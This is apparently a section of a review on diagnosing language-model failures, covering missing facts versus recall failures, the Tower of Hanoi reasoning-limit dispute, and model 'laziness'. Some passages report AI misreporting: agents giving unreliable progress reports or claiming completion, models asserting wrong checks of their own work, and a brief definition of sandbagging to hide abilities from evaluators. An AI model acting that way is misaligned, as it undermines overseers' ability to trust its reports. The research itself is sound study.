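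The labels can still be useful for choosing training data, which is what Chen and colleagues designed them for. Leaving out the training examples made for any one of the three groups slightly lowered a small model's average accuracy. The largest drop, from 29.15% to 28.23%, came from leaving out the examples for the confused group.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used stricter labels in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They generated six answers to each question and treated the model as knowing the fact only if all six were right, and as ignorant only if none were. They left out questions with a mix of right and wrong answers, where they thought the cause was harder to establish. Then they changed the prompt and looked for errors on facts the model knew by this standard.

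Three small open models made such errors on 4% to 24% of the facts they knew. The rates were highest when the prompt included three other questions with wrong answers, but the models made some errors even when told to be "entirely factual and precise". With that instruction, Gemma 2 9B called a solid with five flat faces a "pentagon", though it had previously answered "pentahedron". The number of worked examples in the prompt had also changed, from three to one.

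Simhi and colleagues then tried to fix the errors by adding a sentence that asked for factual answers regardless of any problems in the text. This fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on unknown ones. So the distinction between known and unknown facts predicts which errors a prompt can fix, at least at the two extremes. This result partly follows from the definition of known facts as ones the model had just produced six times in a row. Different models also made these errors on largely different questions, so a list of one model's recall failures is of little use for another.

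### Hidden knowledge

Six wrong answers are thin evidence that a model doesn't have a fact. Even a thousand may not settle it, according to Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. Their measure of knowledge depends on how a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate:

knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

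If a question has one right answer and four wrong ones, and the right answer outscores three of the wrong ones, the model's knowledge of that fact is 0.75. This result depends on whether the scores are external or internal. External scores use the probabilities the model assigns to words, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores come from a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal scores rank answers better than any external scores do.

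The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, books' authors and artists' record labels. On average, the internal scores showed 40% more knowledge than the best external ones, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list themselves. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

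There are two reasons to doubt that the model "knew" these answers. The classifier was trained on answers to about 2,000 other questions, marked right or wrong, so it may have learned general signs of a plausible answer as well as how to read what the model had stored. Recognising a name in a list is also easier than producing it, as the reversed questions showed. Even so, the finding makes it unsafe to infer from repeated wrong answers that the model has not stored the right one. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may be facts that the model would recall in the right context. Nobody outside the companies can run the classifier test on closed models such as GPT-5, because it requires access to their internal activations.

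### When reasoning recovers the fact

Reasoning often recovers facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of such facts but at most about 20% of facts that were not stored. It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on obscure facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

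This is odd, because naming the band that first played at the Boardwalk involves no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the explanation by switching reasoning on and off in three models, so that the stored knowledge stayed the same. They sampled up to 100 answers per question. Even with 100 attempts, the models were more likely to produce at least one right answer with reasoning on, so reasoning helped them recall facts that they did not recall in repeated attempts without it. Reasoning didn't help noticeably more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

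Reasoning helps partly because writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length made a difference. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and filler never worked as well as real reasoning.

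The content of the trace explains most of the remaining benefit. The models tended to write down facts related to the question, as a person trying to remember a name might think back to where they heard it. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. However, the model may invent related facts, and traces that contained invented facts were considerably more likely to end in a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect of cues in 2023. Adding background sentences about the people or things in a question, without the needed fact, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 58% to 64.6%, while adding random sentences from the same Wikipedia pages lowered it to 55%.

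Recall failures are therefore hard to diagnose with the intervention tests. Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question with "Blur". Putting the fact in the prompt corrects the error, which suggests missing information. Turning on reasoning also corrects it, which suggests limited reasoning. But the model had stored the fact, and the question required no reasoning in the ordinary sense. The two tests overlap because reasoning can also supply information, when the model writes facts from its weights into its context and then uses them.

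A model that fails to recall a stored fact may also test positive for lack of effort. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can by default. They do better when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. A model that improves with this instruction counts as disengaged, so one wrong answer about Oasis could look like three different kinds of failure. The paper also finds that further training can improve recall, so the 11% to 12% of facts that the leading models could not recall even with reasoning are not necessarily impossible for them to recall.

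Testing first whether the model has stored the fact, without letting it reason, removes some of the ambiguity. If the model can complete the original passage but not answer the plain question, the error is a recall failure, whichever remedy later fixes it. If it can't complete the passage but reaches the answer by reasoning, it may have inferred the fact from others. Adding filler text can then show whether extra computation is enough to recover a stored fact. These tests require many runs (the full set costs about $500 for a leading model) and a passage that the model probably saw in training. Someone with a single wrong answer and no such passage can at least ask the question in the other direction, several times and in a new conversation. If the model consistently answers correctly, it has very probably stored the fact. If it fails again, the fact may be missing, or it may be stored but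 not recalled.

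## Limits of reasoning

A capacity limit is a failure that persists under the best conditions anyone has tried. It is harder to show than a missing fact because nobody can supply the missing ability and check whether the error disappears. Instead, the evidence has to come from ruling out other causes one at a time.

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how much work it takes to diagnose a reasoning limit. It concerned tests of language models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. The puzzle suits such tests because its rules fit in a few lines of the prompt, so the model has all the facts it needs, and a simple program can check every move.

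### The puzzle and Apple's experiment

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.

The largest disk can reach the third peg only when all the others are out of the way on the spare peg. The solver therefore moves the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk once, and then moves the N − 1 smaller disks on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks, then:

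M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. Adding disks makes the solution much longer, but the method stays the same.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested several reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to write out every move without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. For each model and puzzle size, the researchers used a simulator to check 25 answers. Any legal route to the goal counted as correct, but one illegal move made the answer wrong.

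On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. The models wrote longer reasoning traces as the puzzles grew, but the traces got shorter near the point of collapse, even though most were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this shortening as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning, though it could also reflect a lack of effort.

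In another test, the researchers put the solution method in the prompt as a short recursive procedure. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. This suggests that they struggled to carry out the method, since they no longer had to find it. The researchers got the same result on Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap ends of a board. That result is weaker evidence, because the procedure supplied was a trial-and-error search, and following it by hand may be no easier than solving the puzzle unaided.

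### Running out of room

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the length of the answers. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution for about 12 disks. Some models also stopped listing moves early, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote correct ones with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for a firm estimate.

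In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the collapse comes far too early for the token limit to explain it. At 10 tokens a move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. If so, the right diagnosis would be disengagement or miscalibration rather than the token limit. This could explain lists that break off, but not a wrong 40th move, because a list that merely stops early contains no wrong moves.

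The program test rules out the explanation that the models had no general method for the puzzle. They may have recalled the program from training, since Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard solutions were probably in the training data. Apple tested something else, whether the models could carry out the method themselves. The two results are compatible because the models could state the method but couldn't follow it by hand for 255 moves.

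Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the collapse, since a long list gives the model many chances to pick a bad one. They reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always took the most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random choice it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Randomness was therefore not the cause, and it may even have helped a little.

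Lawsen was right about a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the first version of Apple's paper had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The revised version drops those sizes but still reports that the models mostly failed with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings.

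### Solving a few moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output limit directly by asking for less output at a time. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

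This shows that the length of a single answer was not the only obstacle, at least for this model. It doesn't show that the model couldn't choose a correct move, because the stages still add up to 255 moves and one bad move can spoil the attempt. The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns, which went worse. The pair struggled with as few as four disks, mostly because they got stuck in endless back-and-forth sequences of legal moves.

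The same study found that puzzles with long solutions can be easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That takes almost 200 crossings, but the solver can keep sending two pairs across and bringing one back, so it has very little to keep track of. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a far smaller puzzle with very few valid solutions.

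A model may also fail because it loses track of the disks. When it writes out a list of moves, it has no board to look at, and it may choose sensible moves for a position it has remembered wrongly. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated board. The models made one move at a time, and the software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models' performance collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to an earlier position and then repeated the moves they had made from it.

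So these models still failed when given an external board. However, the researchers gave the board only to versions without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how a reasoning model would do with it. They also ran each test only once. The interactive version may also require a different ability, because a model writing one complete list can reproduce a solution it saw in training, while a model that has strayed from that solution must work out the best move from an unfamiliar position.

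*LEAD* (2026) separates these obstacles better. The prompt always contains the best strategy. In one condition, the model works through many moves in a single long context. In the other, it receives only the current position and writes one move and the resulting position. If a model is accurate on isolated steps but fails in the long context, the accumulated text is causing the failure. Asking for the new position as well as the move also shows whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but wrote down the wrong resulting position.

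### How small errors add up

A model can be very good at each step and still almost never finish a long task. Suppose it gets each Hanoi move right 99% of the time, and that errors are independent. Its chance of a perfect solution is then 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

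This looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of disks, although the model is exactly as good at each move with nine disks as with five.

The real results don't fit a fixed error rate, though. Something makes each move less reliable when the task is larger. If the first error with eight disks typically comes around move 40, the error rate would be about 1 in 40 moves. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time.

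*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that models make mistakes on long tasks because of small errors in attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each step of a task such as addition or the Tower of Hanoi depends on only a few earlier tokens, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors build up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold.

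Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c reduces to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

If two models each solve 50% of 100-move tasks, one with a fixed error rate per move and the other following this formula, the first will solve 71% of 50-move tasks and the second 94%. On 200-move tasks, they will solve 25% and 16%. The formula therefore predicts near-perfect accuracy over a long range of task lengths and then a steep fall, which is closer to what Apple found.

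Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, usually with 200 samples at each length. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept the number of disks at ten and varied how many of the first moves the model had to write. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and gave the model a rule for choosing which disk to move. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The lowest 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted the formula.

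One paper concludes that the collapse in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests came from accumulated random errors, not from a failure of reasoning. The first part of this conclusion is plausible, but the good fit of the paper's formula doesn't prove it. A different assumption about how errors accumulate fitted about as well, and the formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model may have been switching between methods of addition, because the formula worked once the prompt forced it to use a single method. In Apple's data, Claude sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten, so the number of moves already written can't fully explain the errors.

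The second half of the conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include carrying out logical steps reliably, so they count a model's mistakes in following a given procedure as failures of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli count only working out what to do. The scores are consistent with both descriptions, but the remedies differ. Noise calls for shorter contexts, clearer labels or a check after each step, while a model that cannot find a method needs better training or a better method in its prompt.

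### Newer models and tools

The models in these experiments date from 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested a somewhat newer group, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. These included the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The paper reports the same overall pattern, with high accuracy on small puzzles and a sharp drop, often of more than 50%, beyond a size that depends on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Newer models have since replaced these too, and could fail at quite different sizes.

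A model that makes independent slips at a constant 1% per move appears to collapse abruptly on a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with each added disk, as the table above shows. This is why a test proposed by Utsho and colleagues doesn't work. They argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly. They give the same formula for accumulated error in their description of the puzzle, so their results can't settle which kind of model they have.

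Tools make a large difference to accuracy. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on fresh problems from 44 kinds of task, from simple arithmetic to the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5 mini and 44% for GPT-5 nano. Overlong answers can't explain much of this loss, because the benchmark chose problem sizes to fit each model's output limit. For example, a model that can write 32,000 tokens gets a Tower of Hanoi with at most eight disks, whose solution takes about 3,060 tokens, not counting any reasoning. The averages cover all the tasks, so they don't show how much tools helped with the Tower of Hanoi. Tools could help a great deal there, since even the 2025 models could write a program to solve the puzzle and would only have needed to run it.

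Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands. This is fair for testing whether a model can carry out many steps unaided. But the comparison also gives a reason to doubt that the ban tests understanding. If a student could write a correct program to solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, few teachers would conclude from a slip on move 40 that the student didn't understand the puzzle.

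### Long reasoning that gets nowhere

A model that writes thousands of tokens and still gets the answer wrong has not necessarily worked hard and reached its limit. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, give reasons to doubt that the length of a trace reflects useful work. They used Countdown, a game in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In one case DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. After several attempts it gave an expression that equals 0.6 and stated that it equals 0.3.

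Futile reasoning is plausible but wrong work on a problem that is beyond the model. Five open-weight models, given three to eight numbers to combine using each number once, almost never gave up unprompted. When the models were told they could give up, over 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest problems remained. Between 57% and 68% of futile attempts looked sound but contained an error. In one, the model used the number 6 twice, then checked its work and said it had used each number once. In another 30% to 40%, the model kept proposing combinations without end, and in the small remainder it repeated the same steps.

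The length of a reasoning trace does not identify a capacity limit. Qwen3-32B wrote two to three times as much when it attempted problems it usually got wrong as when it refused, but the extra length showed only that it had used more computation. On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, traces got shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed.

Many of these failures may not strictly be capacity limits. Guan and colleagues count a problem as unsolvable for a model if it gets half or fewer of its samples right. A problem the model solves four times in ten therefore counts as unsolvable, although trying again would often work. At least one of the endless attempts stopped only because it hit a limit of 32,000 tokens, and a higher limit might have let some attempts like it succeed.

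The researchers also trained two models to stop sooner. A right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the training turned failed attempts into examples of refusing. On Countdown, the share of the smaller model's failures that were wrong answers rather than refusals fell from 65.5% to 7.0%, while its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. This suggests the model lost little by giving up more often.

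A refusal doesn't prove that a problem was beyond the model. In one of the researchers' examples, the trained model had to make 151 from eight numbers. It reported that it had found no valid expression and that further exploration would be unproductive. The researchers present this as good behaviour, but a solution exists: (65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) ÷ (99 + 68). The model was right to admit that it hadn't solved the problem, but only further attempts or a better prompt could show whether it was able to.

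### What a claim about a limit has to include

A better prompt can raise a model's apparent reasoning limit. When Raju and Netrapalli asked models to multiply long numbers, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write each number as a polynomial first. The number 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. Flash did better with this prompt than either it or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. Someone who had tried only the ordinary prompt would have set Flash's limit too low, and might have paid for the larger model when Flash with the polynomial prompt would have done better.

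The reasoning budget matters just as much. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for 16 disks has 65,535 moves, so even at one token per move it would not fit in 64,000 tokens. No model could write it out within that limit, but a model that can run code could easily produce it with a short program. By contrast, theorists have proved that transformers can in principle carry out any computation if they have unlimited precision and an unlimited reasoning trace. Whether a model can solve the 16-disk puzzle therefore depends on how much it may write, what form the answer must take and which tools it has.

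Failures can be good evidence that a model has a reasoning limit under stated conditions. The problem must have a solution that fits in the token budget with room to reason, and the answers must contain actual mistakes, not just stop early. The failure must also recur over many runs and persist after the obvious remedies, such as supplying the method, shortening the steps or providing a board. By this standard, there is fairly strong evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not reliably write out the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks without tools, using the prompts that researchers tried. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that it couldn't reason about the puzzle.

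Which conditions to test depends on how the model will be used. If a firm lets a model run code, it matters little whether the model can list 255 moves by hand. But it does matter if the firm wants the model to apply a 200-item checklist to a contract, because no program can make those judgments for it and the model could make a mistake on any item.

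## Lack of effort

Users usually call it laziness when a model stops working through a task because of a lack of effort. For example, a model asked to apply a 200-item checklist to a contract may stop at item 120 and return the result. If it finishes the same checklist when the user adds only that an auditor will read the result, it stopped early from lack of effort rather than because it couldn't continue reliably.

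### What can be measured

Researchers cannot observe a language model's effort directly, so they measure what the model did or left out. They can count the requested items missing from an answer or the tokens in a reasoning trace. If they know which files a task requires, they can use an agent's log to count the ones it never opened. They can also check whether the agent returned to the user before finishing the work.

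Early stopping is hard to measure because agents don't report their progress reliably. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) scores progress reports separately from task success. When a report was due in the middle of a task, agents often left it out or called a tool instead. Some reports also changed when the agent had made no progress. An experimenter should therefore compare the finished work with the request and ignore the agent's statement that it is done. The paper also found that different rules for ending a run led to different task outcomes, so an agent that seems to give up early may have been stopped by the software running it.

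These measures show how much work a model did, but not why it didn't do more. If an agent opens only three of the five invoices in a folder, it may have been running at a low effort setting, hit a token limit, or failed to recognise the other two files as invoices.

### Three reasons a model might do less

A model may put in little effort because its effort setting is low. The user may not have chosen that setting, since a company can change the default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in spring 2026. The names of the levels are also a poor guide to how much a model will do. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran models at "high" effort with a cap of 2,048 output tokens, of which up to 80% could go to reasoning. That is about 1,640 tokens, far below the tens of thousands that OpenAI's models can use on a hard problem.

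Low effort may also be a habit that the model learned in training. If the people who graded its answers disliked long ones, the model may give short answers even when a user needs a long one. Raising the effort setting may not change this habit.

A model might make too little effort because its effort setting is low, because it learned the habit in training, or because it is sandbagging, which means underperforming to achieve some end, such as hiding an ability from evaluators. Calling the model lazy doesn't identify which of these is the cause, and the fixes differ. Someone can raise a low setting in seconds, while a trained habit may need a different prompt or more training.

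People never agreed on what caused the best-known complaints about a lazy model. In November 2023, ChatGPT users began to report that it left work unfinished. Sherry reported in *ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness* that one user asked for a 15-entry spreadsheet and got a single entry as a template, with an invitation to fill in the rest. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on 7 December and said such changes could be subtle and take a long time to notice. Some users suspected the company was saving money on computation. Others proposed the "winter break hypothesis", that the model had learned from its training text that people work less in December.

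Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested whether the date affected GPT-4 Turbo's answers by telling it in one prompt that it was May and in another that it was December. The May answers were longer on average, and the developer Theia Vogel reported the same result, but another researcher, Ian Arawjo, could not reproduce a statistically significant difference. The tests also measured only the length of the answers, whereas users were complaining about missing work. In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce the laziness.

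### Missing parts

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured missing work more directly. They used three prompts: a question about quantum physics with several named topics, a request for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a request for a 1,000-word essay on the economics of climate change. They ran each prompt once as written and once with an added instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible. These are the five cases they report, for GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model:

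| Model and task | Words, prompt as written | Words, told to be exhaustive | Missing from the answer to the prompt as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum physics | 313 | 552 | 2 of 5 topics |
| GPT-4o, list of challenges | 299 | 269 | 3 of 8 items |
| GPT-4o, essay | 326 | 988 | About two thirds of the length |
| DeepSeek, quantum physics | 152 | 414 | About 70% of the expected content |
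| DeepSeek, essay | 130 | 712 | 87% of the length |

The GPT-4o essay is the clearest case of disengagement. The model wrote a third of the length the user asked for, then nearly all of it when told to be thorough, so it could write an essay of about that length. The list is a less clear case, because the extra instruction made the answer slightly shorter. GPT-4o can presumably name eight challenges, but this experiment gives no evidence of that.

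The experiment is small, and Ma and Liu don't report how much the answers vary from run to run. They also changed both the instruction and the temperature. The prompt as written ran at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, while the exhaustive version ran at a higher temperature, which adds randomness. The instruction is the more likely reason the essay was three times as long, but the comparison can't establish that. Their measures don't always agree either. The list with five of its eight items scored 0.90 out of 1 for coverage, because that score measured the presence of expected concepts, not the number of items.

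Ma and Liu suggest that the models learned to be brief when developers trained them on human ratings. Raters may have marked down long-winded answers, or developers may have penalised length to prevent rambling. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also cite evidence that such training can make answers longer, so the explanation would need a more specific prediction. Giving a model the same prompts before and after this training would test whether the omissions appear only afterwards.

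Some omissions may happen because the model struggles to handle many requirements together, not because it lacks effort. Small chances of error add up over a list of instructions, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Ma and Liu cite an earlier study by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed ten instructions at once only about 15% of the time. These omissions look the same as laziness from the outside. Difficulty with many requirements doesn't explain the short essays, though, where the main requirement was the length.

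Forgetting the request is a less likely explanation. In another of their experiments, GPT-4o kept track of 12 facts for about 140 turns of conversation, even though every turn added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text. A model that can do this probably didn't lose track of a list of topics in a single prompt.

### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks on a scale up to 100. The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 when a model rated the same tasks twice. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and counting from 1 to 1 billion got a low one. When the models had to choose between two tasks, they usually chose the one they had rated higher in a separate session.

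The models then did the tasks, and a language model graded their answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including "effort and engagement". The researchers also asked for a second motivation rating after each task. These are the correlations between the ratings and the work, averaged over the five models:

| | Rating before the task | Rating after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Judged effort | 0.31 | 0.44 |
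| Judged performance overall | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Length of the answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |

These correlations are moderate. Even at the highest, 0.44, the rating accounts for about 19% of the variation in judged effort. The ratings given afterwards may correlate better because the model could read its answer before rating its motivation.

The judge saw only the text of each answer, so its "effort" score reflects how much effort the answer appeared to take. A long, detailed answer may look effortful even if it came easily, while a short correct one may look careless. The judge also scored effort alongside the other qualities, so it may have given some answers high effort scores because they were good. The overall performance score is the average of all seven qualities, including effort. The two correlations are therefore not independent findings.

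Difficulty could also explain why motivation ratings correlate with performance. For example, a model can't count to 1 billion in one answer. If it gives this task a low motivation rating and then does it badly, both may happen because the task is impossible, and motivation may not have affected the work.

Nahum and colleagues tested whether changing a model's motivation changes its work by putting short statements before the tasks. One promised a $1,000 reward. Another said that the task was probably too difficult and that "there is no point in trying hard". Discouraging statements lowered the models' motivation ratings more than encouraging ones raised them. They also reduced judged effort, performance and response length. Encouraging statements had mixed effects, depending on the model and the statement, although threatening a financial loss had a larger effect than promising a gain in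 four of the five models.

These results show that the statements affected the work, but not that they did so by changing the model's motivation. A model trained to follow instructions may treat the remark that there is no point in trying hard as an instruction, and so do less. The encouraging statements are a better test of the motivation explanation because they ask for nothing specific. They reliably raised the motivation ratings but didn't reliably improve the work, which is hard to explain if the ratings measure something that drives the work.

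The ratings may instead reflect how people write about tasks. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's expectations of humans and at 0.39 with their expectations of AI. The models gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which a text model can't do. People expected high motivation from a human but not from an AI. The evidence supports the conclusion that models give consistent, human-like answers to questions about motivation, and that those answers predict the quality of their work to a limited extent. Nahum and colleagues do not claim that motivation exists inside the models.

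### Offers of money

Belotti and colleagues tested whether promising models a reward changes their accuracy on eight "real-effort tasks", tedious exercises that economists use to measure how hard people work. The tasks included adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying a string of symbols, and a program could check the answers. The researchers gave each task 20 times to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, under a neutral prompt and under prompts that varied in whether they offered money and whether they told the model to act like a human. None of the prompts had a detectable effect on accuracy.

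This weakens the case that models work harder for rewards, but several features of the experiment made an effect hard to detect. With the neutral prompt, the models already got at least 90% right on four of the tasks, which left little room for improvement. They had plenty of room to improve on Sudoku (25%) and counting zeros (27%), but any answer over 2,048 tokens counted as wrong, so a model that responded to the offer by reasoning for longer could have lost marks. The models with adjustable reasoning were also already set to "high".

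In 2023 Vogel reported that ChatGPT's answers were 13% longer when she offered a $200 tip than when she refused to tip. The two findings are compatible, because a longer answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

The tasks also show why it is risky to infer a lack of effort from errors. Almost anyone who takes care can count the zeros in a table of 150 digits, so a person who gets it wrong probably didn't bother. The models added three numbers correctly every time but usually miscounted the zeros, and Belotti and colleagues attribute the miscounts to known weaknesses in counting. A model's wrong count is therefore evidence of limited ability rather than low effort.

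### Reasoning length and difficulty

If models rationed their effort sensibly, they would reason longer on harder problems. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the length of a reasoning trace should be proportional to the smallest number of steps needed to solve the problem. That number is usually impossible to calculate, so the paper tests two consequences of the proposal.

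A problem with more steps should therefore get a longer trace. The researchers wrote 40 problems and made 30 versions of each, with version 1 applying an operation once and version 30 applying it 30 times. They gave these to ten open models and calculated the rank correlation between the number of steps and the average trace length, where 1 means that the average trace gets longer with every added step. Nine of the models scored between 0.97 and 1. The smallest DeepSeek model scored 0.88 overall but −0.35 on language problems, where it tended to write less as steps were added.

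The other consequence is that two unrelated questions asked together should need about as much reasoning as the two asked separately. Zhang and colleagues combined 250 pairs of mathematics questions from different subjects and measured the mismatch:

mismatch = total of |L(A and B together) − (L(A) + L(B))| ÷ total of (L(A) + L(B))

Here L is the average length of the trace, and each total runs over all the pairs. If A takes 1,000 tokens and B takes 2,000, the pair should take about 3,000. A mismatch of one third means the model used about 2,000 or 4,000 instead. The ten models, including two that developers had trained specifically to control the length of their reasoning, scored between 0.32 and 0.53.

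These models did adjust how long they reasoned to the difficulty of the problem, but only roughly. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* overstates the result in its headline, since nearly all the models reasoned for longer on the harder versions. The headline does fit one example from the paper, in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add some numbers and square the sum. It was also right 12.5% less often on the simpler problem. If the researchers drew eight samples per question for this example, as they did in their main tests, the difference in accuracy is one answer out of eight.

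The mismatch score also has limits as a measure of laziness. It counts too much reasoning and too little as the same error. Random variation in length also raises the score, so even a model that followed the rule perfectly on average would score above zero. The rule itself is an assumption about efficient reasoning. A model that uses fewer tokens to answer two questions together than separately may be skipping necessary reasoning, or it may be saving tokens by not introducing and checking each answer separately.

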